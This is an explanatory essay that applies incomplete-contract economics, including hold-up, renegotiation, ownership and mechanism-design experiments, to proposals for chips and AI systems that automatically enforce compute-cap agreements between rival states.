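# Incomplete contracts and the rigidity of fully automated enforcement

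## What are incomplete contracts and automated enforcement?

An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves out, or gets wrong, what the parties should do in some of the situations that arise after they sign it. Practically every agreement is incomplete, from a lease to an arms treaty, and people usually cope by amending the text, overlooking a breach, or letting a judge work out what a clause should mean. In automated enforcement, a machine applies the agreement's terms or penalties when a coded condition holds, with no human decision at that moment. Economists have had a formal theory of incomplete contracts since the 1980s, and programmers have been automating contracts since the 1990s. Both subjects are now relevant to proposals to let AI chips and AI systems enforce agreements between states.

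Suppose two rival powers, both leaders in AI, fear that a race between them will end badly. They agree that neither will train a model with more than, say, 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Neither trusts the other to comply, so every advanced AI chip in both countries carries a security processor, inside a tamper-proof case, that blocks any training run above the cap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a mechanism, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine how states could use it with one another. In their version, the chips accept a new rule only when all the participating states, or a large share of them, have signed it cryptographically, so neither power can drop the cap alone.

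A year later, a criminal group releases malware that spreads through hospitals and power grids in both countries. Engineers on both sides conclude that a model somewhat above the cap could find and repair the flaws the malware exploits. Both governments want that model, but the chips block the run because the rule depends only on the number of operations.

The attack is a contingency, meaning an event or state of the world that changes what the parties would want their agreement to require. A complete contract would include a term covering it. Hart (2017), in his economics Nobel lecture *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a complete contract as one whose text covers everything that can ever happen. He adds that actual contracts are ambiguous and poorly worded, and leave out important things. In 1983 he and Sanford Grossman came to think that the critical question about such a contract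 is who has the right to decide about the things it leaves out, which they called the residual control right.

The two powers can still fix this by renegotiating, which means replacing the agreed terms with new ones by consent after events have unfolded. If both want the model, both sign a higher cap and the chips accept it. Renegotiation is harder if the malware hits only one of them, because the other can demand concessions in return for its signature. The victim has filled its data centres with locked chips, so it has little choice but to agree. Economists call it hold-up when one party uses another's sunk investment to extract better terms.

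The powers could instead have given a joint panel the authority, from the start, to decide within limits when the cap applies. Such a panel would be an escape valve, a built-in way for people to pause, override, amend or leave an agreement that machines enforce. But a panel that can approve a run both sides need could also be pressured by one side into approving a run that only that side wants. The cap was worth signing because it was a binding commitment, a promise that its maker cannot later revoke alone, or can revoke only with serious consequences for itself. If either power could lift the cap by declaring an emergency, the other would have to wonder whether each emergency was real.

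### Three ways a text can fail

A contract may have no term at all for an event that occurs. Hart illustrates this with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and nothing in the contract clearly forbids it, so the mine may be within its rights to deliver it. Because the plant has no good alternative supplier, the mine can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

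The chip agreement has gaps like this too. It caps training runs, but a country can also use computing power to run the models it already has as research assistants that look for better training methods. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more chips could do this under a cap on training. When people enforce an agreement, a gap like this starts an argument about what the parties meant, but a chip runs any computation that no rule blocks, so its owner decides what happens in the cases the drafters forgot.

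A text can also be clear but wrong for the event. In the malware case, the cap plainly covers the defensive run, and both parties wish it did not. A cap can also turn out to be too loose. If researchers discovered a training method that reached the same capability with a hundredth of the operations, every chip would still apply the cap exactly, but the cap would no longer limit the capability the two powers feared. This is a standard objection to rules based on computing power. Aarne and Petrie accept that algorithmic progress would continue under such caps, but reply that the same advances usually also help those who train the largest models, so it is probably enough to govern a moving frontier. That seems fair, though it relies on somebody continuing to update the rule as the frontier moves. Aarne and Petrie want states to keep renegotiating the thresholds that decide which chips and clusters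 the agreement covers.

The remaining failure occurs when a contract has the right content but depends on a fact the enforcer cannot check. Suppose the drafters foresaw an attack and exempted any training run whose purpose is defence. The enforcer may have no way to check that purpose. Contract theorists distinguish observable facts, which the parties can see for themselves, from verifiable facts, which they can prove to whoever enforces the agreement. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) treats the cost to a party of satisfying itself that something happened as separate from the cost of producing hard evidence for an outsider such as a court. Digital technology often lowers the first cost but raises the second, because digital records are easy to tamper with.

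When a chip enforces an agreement, a condition is "verifiable" only if it can be proved to the processor. Both governments may know that a run is defensive, but the processor detects only arithmetic. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty determining even whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Whether a use is malicious often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which the chip cannot observe. The exemption for defensive runs is therefore either useless, because the chip does not apply it, or a loophole, because the chip accepts any run that its owner labels defensive.

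These failures need different remedies, and a longer contract helps mainly with gaps. When a term turns out to be wrong, somebody must have the authority to set it aside. When the machine cannot check a fact, the system needs better instruments or a human judge.

### How a machine enforces an agreement

Automating a contract does not require AI. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The term now usually refers to a program that can move assets by itself on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that none of them can alter it unnoticed. Szabo (1996), in a later essay with the same main title, explained that he called these contracts smart because they can do much more than paper ones, and that the word did not imply the use of AI.

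Szabo describes the vending machine as the ancestor of smart contracts. It takes coins and dispenses the product and change without relying on a clerk or a court. Szabo observes that this is safe as long as the money in the till is less than the cost of breaking in. The sale is also so quick that very little can happen to make either side want different terms, so the contract is about as close to complete as contracts get. A treaty between AI powers, by contrast, might have to last for decades, with something closer to the balance of power at stake.

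Automated enforcement takes three main forms, which differ in what the machine controls. In escrow, the parties hand over assets in advance and a program releases them when a condition holds. Gans gives the example of a payment that falls due only if it rains in a certain place next Thursday. The code relies on a source of weather data that the parties agree on, so it can enforce the wrong outcome if the data are wrong. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before AI matches and then exceeds human ability in every area, notes that escrow also cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, which limits its use in bargains over wealth that AI might create.

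A hardware lock leaves the asset with its user and controls whether it works. The chip cap is one example, and Szabo's 1994 essay describes another for a car bought with a loan. If the buyer stops paying, control of the car's keys returns to the bank, which might be cheaper and more effective than sending somebody to seize the car. Szabo adds that the scheme would need "hardship and operational exceptions", so that the car isn't shut off while it is doing 75 mph on the freeway, for example.

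Programmed sanctions leave the forbidden act possible but attach an automatic penalty to it. Forethought describes states handing decisions to AI systems that retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer makes sense because deterrence has failed. The essay compares this to "Dead Hand", a mechanism for guaranteed nuclear retaliation, except that the AI version could answer a small violation with a small response. Each side could also install a system able to damage its own country if its government broke the agreement. Inspection is the weak point, because the other side must be able to confirm that the system would really do this.

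Szabo distinguishes proactive security, which prevents a breach, from reactive security, which punishes one. A combination lock on a room full of trade secrets is proactive, while courts and police are reactive. Escrow can do both. A buyer whose money is already held by the program cannot refuse to pay, and a deposit collected in advance serves as a fine if the program confiscates it after a breach.

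The difference matters most when something unforeseen happens. Under a penalty, the power facing the malware could still train its model and accept the sanction if it judged that worthwhile. A lock removes that option. But a lock that misfires only stops a computation, whereas a retaliation system triggered by an innocent event could start a conflict.

Agreements can also be only partly automated. Aarne and Petrie distinguish ruleset agreements, whose rules the chips enforce directly, from verification agreements, in which the chips only report whether each side is complying and governments decide how to respond. A state can leave a verification agreement overnight but not a ruleset agreement, although a state that makes its own chips could leave the latter gradually by producing unlocked ones, which would give the others time to react.

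### Why the question arises in AI governance

Firms can take a broken contract to court, but no court can compel great powers, so some mutually beneficial deals between them are impossible. The forum post *Freeing Thucydides* gives the usual reasoning: a state that disarms has only its neighbours' promises to protect it, and a rising power cannot bind itself to keep its promises later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can.

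Forethought puts numbers on what such rivals stand to lose. Imagine that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could take almost everything. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Suppose also that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so that the value of a quantity is its logarithm. The gamble is then worth

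½ · log₁₀(10,000) + ½ · log₁₀(1) = 2,

which is the value of 100 units for certain. An agreement to split everything evenly would give each side 5,000, fifty times as much.

The case for a deal depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If governments simply wanted as much as possible, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, and they would gain nothing from a deal. But great powers probably fear losing everything more than they want to own everything, and if so, both should sign while the outcome is uncertain. Once one side becomes confident that it would win, however, it can keep its 5,000 units or break the agreement and take 10,000, and neither sanctions nor a damaged reputation will do much to deter it.

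This is why there is interest in agreements that enforce themselves, which might let rivals share power without a single ruler above them. Forethought discusses one possibility, a jointly built military force controlled by AI systems that are bound to the terms of the deal. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. It presents this as a self-executing way for states to make commitments to each other.

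Such arrangements may not avoid a single ruler. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that a settlement of this kind ends in a singleton, one body that holds all the hard power in the world and can keep it indefinitely. The terms would favour whoever was powerful when the bargain was made, and if those people had bad goals, the settlement could make those goals permanent. That worry seems right at least for an enforcer that nobody can amend, which would amount to a ruler whose orders were all fixed at the start.

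Proposals for an AI deal between the US and China are no longer unusual. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI. According to the American think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP itself wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The negotiators of any such deal will have to decide how much of its enforcement to automate.

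Jeremy Sklaroff argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that ordinary contracts get much of their value from vague terms such as "commercially reasonable", which a court can interpret later, and from each party's freedom to forgive a breach to preserve a good relationship. A smart contract executes as written and allows only the changes its authors planned for.

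Rivals with no court above them can more easily believe a promise that nobody can change. But sooner or later something they did not foresee will happen, and they will want someone to be able to change it.

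## Why are agreements incomplete, and does it matter?

Economists usually attribute incompleteness to transaction costs, the costs of making and policing a deal. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) notes that most models in the field follow the economist Oliver Williamson, who wrote about these costs in the 1970s and 1980s. Parties have trouble foreseeing events, covering the events they do foresee would take a very long document, and a court would then have to enforce it.

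People often fail to foresee what will happen, even in small matters. Tirole (1999) uses the lecture that became *Incomplete Contracts* as an example. He agreed to give it before he had thought through what he would say, and there was no precise definition of what a proper lecture on the topic would be.

Even when drafters have good foresight, the work of writing a complete agreement grows quickly with the number of facts it depends on. If the right cap on AI training depended on ten yes-or-no facts, a complete treaty might need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clauses. With twenty such facts, it might need more than a million.

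Enforcement is a separate problem. In a model that Oliver Hart and John Moore published in 1988, a court cannot tell who is at fault when a planned trade does not happen. The buyer and seller both know whether the buyer rejected good merchandise or junk, but neither can prove it to the court. Because the blame is observable but not verifiable, a contract can't be written to penalize only the buyer who rejects good merchandise.

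Tirole thinks problems like these explain why patents have survived. Once an invention exists, it would be better to pay the inventor a prize and let everybody use the invention cheaply. But it is hard to describe in advance what would make an unknown invention valuable, and people don't trust a judge to value it afterwards, because the judge might be incompetent or collude with one side. So governments grant monopolies, which are inefficient but don't require anyone to value the invention.

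Incompleteness matters only if it changes what the parties end up with. Tirole regards a simple contract as only apparently incomplete if it delivers the best outcome the parties could reach. For example, a flat cap on training runs would be harmless if no exception could improve the outcome.

### Why contracts stay vague when the stakes are high

Very large commercial contracts are full of vague phrases like "best efforts" and "reasonable care". Drafting costs alone are unlikely to explain this, because a few more lawyers cost little next to a billion-dollar deal, and one would expect contracts to become more precise as the stakes rise. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require drafting to be expensive.

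In one model, a purchaser hires a contractor who can choose any level of effort on a continuous scale. Before offering terms, the purchaser designs a system of evidence that can prove a breach. The more actions the evidence can distinguish, the more precise the contract can be, but each distinction adds costs. Front-end costs, such as foresight and drafting, apply to every distinction in the contract, whether or not it turns out to matter. Back-end costs, such as collecting proof, arise only for what the contractor actually does.

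Suppose the contract already recognises several levels of effort, and the purchaser considers adding another in the middle of a gap of width 2t between two of them. The drafters must distinguish every action in the upper half of the gap from every action in the lower half, so the cost is proportional to t². The new level affects only contractors whose ideal level lies in the gap, and their share is proportional to t. Each of them was already close to the ideal, where small errors hardly matter, so the value of each correction is proportional to t². The total benefit is therefore proportional to t³.

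Suppose the benefit of a new level is t³ and its cost is 0.01 × t². When t is 0.1, the benefit is 0.001 and the cost is 0.0001, so the level is worth adding. When t is 0.001, the cost is ten times the benefit. A lower drafting cost moves the point at which the purchaser should stop adding levels, but there is such a point for any cost above zero. The best contract therefore has a finite number of levels, and Corrao and colleagues call such contracts coarse.

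Back-end costs alone, however large, don't make the best contract coarse. The purchaser pays them only for actions that contractors take, and the contract influences which actions those are. The costs and benefits of extra precision therefore stay similar in size, and the best contract is complete. When both kinds of cost are present, the best contract is coarse again. Corrao and colleagues' limit on the number of levels doesn't depend on the value of each extra unit of effort, so a billion-dollar contract can be as vague as a small one.

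The cap on training runs in the malware example is about as coarse as a rule can be, since it sorts all runs into just two classes.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, argues that language models could make contracts more complete by making drafting very cheap, though breaches would remain hard to prove. The theorem suggests that the limit on the number of levels rises roughly in inverse proportion to the front-end cost, so drafting at a tenth of the cost would allow perhaps ten times as many levels, but never a complete contract. This result may not carry over to treaties, because the purchaser in the model can impose an arbitrarily large fine for any breach it can prove, and one great power can't do that to another.

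### Contracts about payoffs

Maskin and Tirole accept that these costs exist but deny that they explain much in the models economists use. In those models, people decide how much to invest by working out what they expect to gain, so they must know their possible payoffs and how likely each is, even if they can't describe the events that would produce them. Maskin and Tirole argue that this knowledge is enough to write a contract that works as well as a complete one.

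Suppose two firms know that one of several future designs will be valuable, but don't know what any of them will look like. They can number the designs and agree on how to divide the value in each case. Once the designs exist, both firms can see which one belongs to which number, and they fill in the physical details.

No court can see what the firms see, so each firm may be tempted to lie. The contract therefore includes a game of messages and fines that the firms play after the event. Its rules refer only to what the firms announce and propose, not to the facts themselves. John Moore and Rafael Repullo had shown in 1988 how to design such games so that telling the truth is the only equilibrium.

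Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, work through a small example. A seller has a good that is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both will learn which it is, but they can't prove it to a court. They would like the price to be half the value, which means 35 or 10, and they sign a contract with these rules:

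1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If the seller does not object, they trade at 35 or 10 accordingly.
2. If the seller challenges the announcement, the buyer immediately pays a fine of 25 to a third party. The buyer then receives a new offer, at a price of 75 after "high" or 25 after "low".
3. If the buyer accepts the new offer, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer rejects it, the seller also pays a fine of 25, and the third party destroys the good.

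The payoffs that matter most are these:

| True value | Announcement | What happens next | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | high | no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| 70 | low | no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| 70 | low | challenge, buyer accepts | 20 | 50 |
| 70 | low | challenge, buyer rejects | −25 | −25 |
| 20 | low | no challenge | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | low | challenge, buyer accepts | −30 | 50 |
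| 20 | low | challenge, buyer rejects | −25 | −25 |

Economists solve this game by reasoning backward from the last move, and they call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A buyer who has lied about a valuable good will accept the new offer, because 20 is better than −25. The seller expects this and will challenge the lie, since 50 is better than 10. The buyer expects the challenge, so he tells the truth and gets 35. If the good really is worth only 20, the buyer would reject the new offer and a challenge would cost the seller 25, so the seller doesn't challenge. In equilibrium nobody pays a fine, and the price depends on the good's value even though no court can observe it.

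The general theorem requires both parties to learn the true state when it arrives and to start with the same beliefs about the probabilities of the payoffs. The ideal contract must also be "welfare-neutral", meaning that it gives the parties the same utilities in any two states that differ only in ways irrelevant to their preferences. Most models of incomplete contracts meet this condition, but the standard model of an employer who cannot observe effort does not. A risk-neutral employer has the same preferences over money whether profits are high or low, but should still pay more when they are high, because high profits are evidence that the employee worked hard.

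The last condition is that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole show that in standard models the result holds even with renegotiation if the parties are at least slightly risk averse. They also suggest that perfectly rational parties could, in principle, find a way to commit.

If these mechanisms worked in practice, they would undermine much of the theory of institutions, which compares ways of living with incomplete contracts, such as giving one side ownership or residual control rights. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening point out in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014) that such comparisons are moot if a mechanism can achieve the ideal outcome anyway. Maskin himself later asked why nobody seems to use these mechanisms if they are so good.

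### What renegotiation does to the scheme

The game above would still work if the parties could renegotiate, because its prices split the value evenly, which is probably the split they would reach if they bargained from scratch. Renegotiation becomes a problem when they need a different split.

Tirole gives an example in which a research unit tries to produce an innovation for a customer. A successful innovation would be worth 100 to the customer, and the two agree on a price of 80 to give the unit a strong reason to work hard. They can't describe the innovation in advance, so their contract says that the unit will present a technique, which the customer will either take for 80 or refuse and pay nothing. It also forbids renegotiation and any other trade between them. If they can keep to that, the contract works, because the customer gains 20 by accepting a useful technique and nothing by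 refusing it, and has no reason to accept a useless one.

Now suppose they can renegotiate. The customer refuses the technique and pretends it is worthless. Both know it isn't, so they bargain again, and an even split gives a price of 50. The unit can foresee this, so it works only as hard as it would for a price of 50. Tirole shows that no contract, even one involving a third party, can give the unit more than half the value. If the ideal arrangement would give it more than half, the parties do no better with a contract than without one. Both sides in this example are risk neutral, so the solution that depends on risk aversion doesn't work here.

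Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal published a similar result the same year. Both results rely on complexity. A buyer and a seller know that one of n possible goods will be the right one to trade, but they don't know which, and they can't commit not to renegotiate. As n grows, the best contract becomes worth little more than no contract.

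Suppose a contract specifies one good in advance and fixes its price. If two goods are equally likely to be the right one, the contract specifies the right one half the time, but if there are a hundred, it does so only one time in a hundred. When it specifies the wrong one, the parties bargain almost as if they had signed nothing. Adding a game in which the parties send messages doesn't help much, because the game deters lies with outcomes that are bad for both parties, and they would renegotiate any such outcome.

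A contract can be worthless even when the trade isn't complex. Tirole notes that the results of Hart and Moore and of Segal concern investments that mainly benefit the investor, such as a seller's effort to cut its own costs. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch found that when an investment mainly benefits the other side, as the research does here, even the best contract is worthless under some conditions, no matter how few goods there are.

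So the dispute depends largely on whether the parties can commit not to renegotiate. Human parties usually can't, because if they both want a new agreement later, nobody has a reason to stop them.

### A machine that refuses to renegotiate

A program might be able to stop the parties from renegotiating. Suppose it holds both the research unit's technique and the customer's money, and accepts no new instructions. If the customer refuses to pay 80, the program deletes the technique. The customer can no longer refuse and then bargain the price down to 50, so it pays 80, and the unit has good reason to work hard. Automation would then reduce the harm from incompleteness, which is why some economists have proposed running such mechanisms on a blockchain.

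This works only if the machine controls everything the parties might want to trade. If the research unit keeps a copy of the technique, the parties can make a second deal outside the program. A lock on every advanced chip is harder to get around than a program that holds only money, though two governments that both wanted to evade it could build unlocked chips together.

The two powers in the malware example could use a message game to settle whether a training run is defensive, which their chips can't check. The power under attack would announce that its run was defensive, and its rival could accept or challenge the claim. If challenged, the first power would have to either abandon the run or carry it out in a shared facility and give the rival a copy of the model. A government that only wanted to repair its hospitals should accept the shared facility, while one seeking an advantage should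 refuse. Suitable fines on both sides would make false claims and frivolous challenges unprofitable. The machines would need to check signatures and deposits, but not the purpose of the run.

But the theorem assumes that the parties, even if they can't foresee physical events, know which payoffs are possible and how likely each one is. That seems reasonable for a firm buying components, but much less so for governments trying to guess what a new kind of AI will be worth to them in ten years. If they get the payoffs wrong, automated enforcement that doesn't allow renegotiation will hold them to the mistake.

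### What a little doubt does

The mechanism also requires common knowledge. Both parties must know the value of the good, know that the other knows it, and so on. Philippe Aghion and four co-authors showed in 2012 that arbitrarily small departures from common knowledge can destroy the truthful equilibrium. *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2014) applies the argument to the buyer and seller described above.

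Suppose that high and low values are equally likely, and that each party receives a private signal of the value that is right 99% of the time. Suppose also that everybody is expected to tell the truth. A buyer gets a low signal and announces "low", but the seller challenges. In a truthful equilibrium, the seller would do this only after a high signal, so one of the two signals must be wrong. Each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the buyer now values the good at

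½ · 70 + ½ · 20 = 45.

The new offer is only 25, so the buyer accepts it. The seller should therefore challenge even after a low signal, because a successful challenge brings 50 instead of 10. This means that truth-telling by everyone is not an equilibrium. Better signals don't solve the problem. If they were wrong only one time in a million, disagreements would be much rarer, but a buyer who faced one would still value the good at 45.

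Blocking renegotiation does not help with this problem. Rival governments would probably face it, because they would rarely have the same information about who launched a cyberattack or how bad it was.

### How people play these games

Aghion and colleagues tested the mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. In each round, a buyer received a sealed container worth 70 or 20, and the buyer and the seller each saw a ball drawn from it. Each student played ten rounds with perfect information, where all the balls were red in a container worth 70 and blue in one worth 20. In another ten rounds, with noise, one or two of the twenty balls were the wrong colour. A computer acted as the arbitrator, collecting the fines and cancelling the trade after a rejected offer. The students couldn't renegotiate, so the mechanism already had the commitment that a machine is supposed to provide.

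Aghion and colleagues found that buyers lied about valuable goods more than 30% of the time, even with perfect information. The students could follow the game, since sellers challenged over 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of truthful announcements, and buyers who had lied accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. But many buyers feared that a seller would challenge them even if they told the truth. When the experimenters changed the rules so that sellers couldn't challenge an announcement of "high", lying fell sharply.

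When signals were noisy, with 90% or 95% accuracy, the share of buyers who announced "low" after a high signal rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. In a further experiment with signals that were 99% accurate, buyers lied roughly as often as at 95%. Lies remained common even when announcements of "high" were protected from challenge.

Fehr and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the seller first decides how much effort to put into the good. According to their *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), high effort costs the seller 120 and makes the good worth 260, for a total gain of 140, while low effort costs 30 and makes it worth 120, for a total gain of 90. The buyer announces a value between 100 and 300, and the price rises with the announcement. If the seller challenges the announcement,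 the buyer pays a fine of 250 and can then buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays 250.

In theory, this should produce high effort and honest announcements. In the experiment, sellers chose high effort in only 57% of rounds, and 54% of the announcements that followed high effort were small lies. The typical small lie was to announce 240 when the good was worth 260, which saved the buyer 15. Sellers challenged this announcement only 18% of the time.

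The sellers had good reason to hold back, because buyers rejected about 80% of the new offers. A buyer who had announced 240 could still buy the good for 245 after a challenge. Rejecting that offer cost the buyer 15 and the seller 745: the price of 245, the buyer's fine of 250 that the seller would have received, and the seller's own fine of 250. A buyer would therefore reject the offer if they were willing to pay about two cents to make the seller lose a dollar, as many people are when they have just lost 250.

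Fehr and colleagues first tried to fix this by cutting all the prices by 20, which made honesty more attractive to buyers. Small lies after high effort fell to 16%, but buyers still rejected four out of five new offers. The average total gain for a pair was −7.9 in the first five rounds, compared with 90 for a pair that traded a low-effort good. It rose to 97.9 in the next five.

Next, they kept the lower prices and cut the fine to 80. After high effort, 41% of buyers now announced the lowest possible value, expecting a challenge. This was safer than being honest, because a buyer who did it was sure of at least 75, while an honest buyer could get 90 but risked losing 80 if the seller challenged anyway.

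When the pairs could choose whether to use the mechanism, only 35% kept it in the version with lower prices and 36% in the version with the smaller fine. In the lower-price version, 154 of the 171 sellers who traded without the mechanism went back to low effort.

A third redesign did better. The buyer and seller announce a value at the same time, and if they disagree, the seller pays a fine immediately, before deciding whether to challenge. The seller can no longer avoid the fine by not challenging, and a seller who has just lost money because of a buyer's lie is also angry. Under the original rules, a seller who expected the buyer to retaliate would challenge a small lie only if willing to lose $1.27 for each dollar the challenge cost the buyer, and few sellers are. With the same prices and fines, the redesign lowers that figure to about 52 cents. The published paper, *Behavioral Constraints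 on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021), reports high rates of truth-telling and efficiency for the new mechanism. In theory, though, both sides can in some cases settle on the same false announcement.

Honesty may also make the designer's job easier. In the Melbourne experiments, most buyers who told the truth believed lying would have paid them more. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, prove that a much simpler mechanism is enough if people have even a tiny preference for honesty and the designer can punish them suitably.

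These results suggest that such mechanisms can work. But Fehr and colleagues had to watch people misuse earlier versions before they found one that worked well, and they stress that a mechanism has to suit the people who will use it. Governments would have far fewer chances to experiment, and their early attempts could be very expensive.

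## When does renegotiation help, and when does it do harm?

Outside the laboratory, people who find that a contract no longer suits them usually renegotiate it. For example, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, describe a contract to resurface two miles of highway. Once work begins, the contractor and the engineers may discover that the ground underneath is unstable and that they need to dig up some sections and add gravel. If nobody could change the contract, the contractor would have to waste good asphalt on bad ground. Both sides can do better by agreeing on a different job at a different price.

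The harm from renegotiation comes before anything has gone wrong. In Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine, the plant's owner doesn't know that ash will turn out to be the problem. But the owner does know that if the plant is next to a single mine, the mine's owner can hold it up by demanding a higher price. So the plant's owner may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport. The fear of a hold-up would then make electricity more expensive, even though nobody would observe one.

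In the formal models, renegotiation goes smoothly and ends in an efficient deal. All the loss comes from investments that people don't make because they expect to share the returns. If a contract can specify the investment, this problem disappears. For example, the mine could pay the plant in advance to locate next door. But the plant might also need a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently, and that is harder to specify in a contract than the plant's location.

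### Ownership and the right to decide

Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that ownership can protect an investment when a contract can't. The owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover. The right to decide which coal to dig lets the mine's owner hold up the plant. If the plant's owner buys the mine in advance, they can order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses to supply it, so they can safely build next door.

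However, the mine's manager has now lost that control. If she thinks of a cheaper way to run the mine, she can no longer try it without permission, as she could when she owned the mine. Her boss can demand a share of the savings in return for agreeing, so she has less reason to look for such ideas. The purchase makes sense only if the plant's investment matters more than hers. If hers matters more, the mine should stay independent or even buy the plant.

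Buying the mine also achieves little if only its current manager can run it, because the manager can then demand a large raise for switching to low-ash coal. Hart and Moore concluded in 1990 that indispensable people should own the assets they work with, and that assets that are much more productive together should have the same owner.

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied this reasoning to prisons in 1997. Government contracts with private prison companies cover food, health care and education in detail, but say much less about the use of force and the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. A government that owns the prison can forbid this, but its warden has less reason than a private company to develop better rehabilitation programmes. The three economists concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak, while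 private garbage collection makes sense.

Control can also move from one party to another. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often give the investor control of the board if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. If the firm does very well, the investor gives up most of its control. These clauses specify only who makes the decisions, so a machine could enforce them without judging what the firm should do next.

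Great powers can't buy each other, so ownership could help them only with particular assets, such as a shared data centre.

### When the new promise is no better than the old one

Hart uses a loan to show how renegotiation can go wrong in opposite ways. A mine's manager owes an investor $80 this year. The mine will earn $100 next year and then be worthless. The investor could seize the equipment today and sell it for $60. No court can verify what the mine earns, so the manager can pocket the revenue.

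Suppose the manager has the $80. She can refuse to pay it and offer slightly more than $60 instead. The investor will accept, because selling the equipment would bring in less. Investors who expect this will lend less, and some good mines will never open.

Now suppose the manager has only $40. The mine is worth more running than sold, so both sides would gain from a new deal in which she pays the investor part of next year's $100. But once she has that money, no one can force her to hand it over. The investor therefore sells the equipment for $60, and $40 of value is lost.

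So renegotiation weakened a promise the manager could have kept, and it couldn't rescue a mine that both sides wanted to save. Rivals with no court to enforce their agreements likewise gain little from being free to write new terms if they can't commit to those either.

### What a rigid contract is worth

Renegotiation can cause hold-up, a harm to weigh against the cost of rigidity. Suppose a seller can spend 30 on a machine that raises the gains from trade by 50, for a net gain of 20. If the two sides will renegotiate the price later and split the gains evenly, the seller gets only 25. That is less than the machine costs, so the seller doesn't buy it.

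If a fixed price gives the seller all 50, the seller buys the machine and makes a net gain of 20. The buyer can ask for its share as a payment in advance.

The fixed price changes the seller's decision only if the machine costs between 25 and 50. If it cost 24, the seller would buy it even while expecting an even split.

Now add a 5% chance that the trade turns out to be useless, so that carrying out the contract brings no gain and costs the buyer an amount L. If nobody can stop the contract, its expected value to the two sides together is

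0.95 × 50 − 30 − 0.05 × L = 17.5 − 0.05 × L.

This is positive only if L is below 350. If L is higher, the parties would do better with a contract they can renegotiate, even though the seller would then not invest.

The limit depends heavily on how likely the bad event is:

| Chance of the bad event | The rigid contract is worthwhile if L is below |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,950 |
| 5% | 350 |
| 10% | 150 |
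| 20% | 50 |
| 40% | 0 |

A loss of 350 on a deal that was supposed to create 50 would be unusual for a firm buying components, but less unusual for a government whose chips block it from training a model that could protect its hospitals. The parties can also lose by misjudging the probability. If they believe it is 1% and it is really 10%, they will accept a rigid contract with an L of 1,000 and lose 85 on average.

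Ideally, they would keep the price fixed and stop the contract only when the bad event occurs. That would be worth 17.5 however large L is. But somebody would have to tell a real emergency from an excuse, which is the main difficulty in designing an escape valve.

### Contracts as reference points

Flexible terms may also cause resentment. Hart argues that fully rational parties would use mechanisms like Maskin and Tirole's, and that the absence of such mechanisms from real contracts suggests people aren't fully rational. In 2008 he and Moore proposed a theory in which people care about whether the other side has treated them well. Someone who feels badly treated can respond with what they call shading, which means performing less well without breaking the contract. A seller might deliver slightly poor goods, and a buyer might withhold information that would make the seller's job easier.

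"Contracts as Reference Points" assumes that both sides regard terms as fair if they agreed on them in a competitive market, where each could have gone elsewhere. But if the contract leaves something open, each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows it. The further the actual outcome falls short of that, the more that side shades, meaning it performs less well in ways a court can't penalize.

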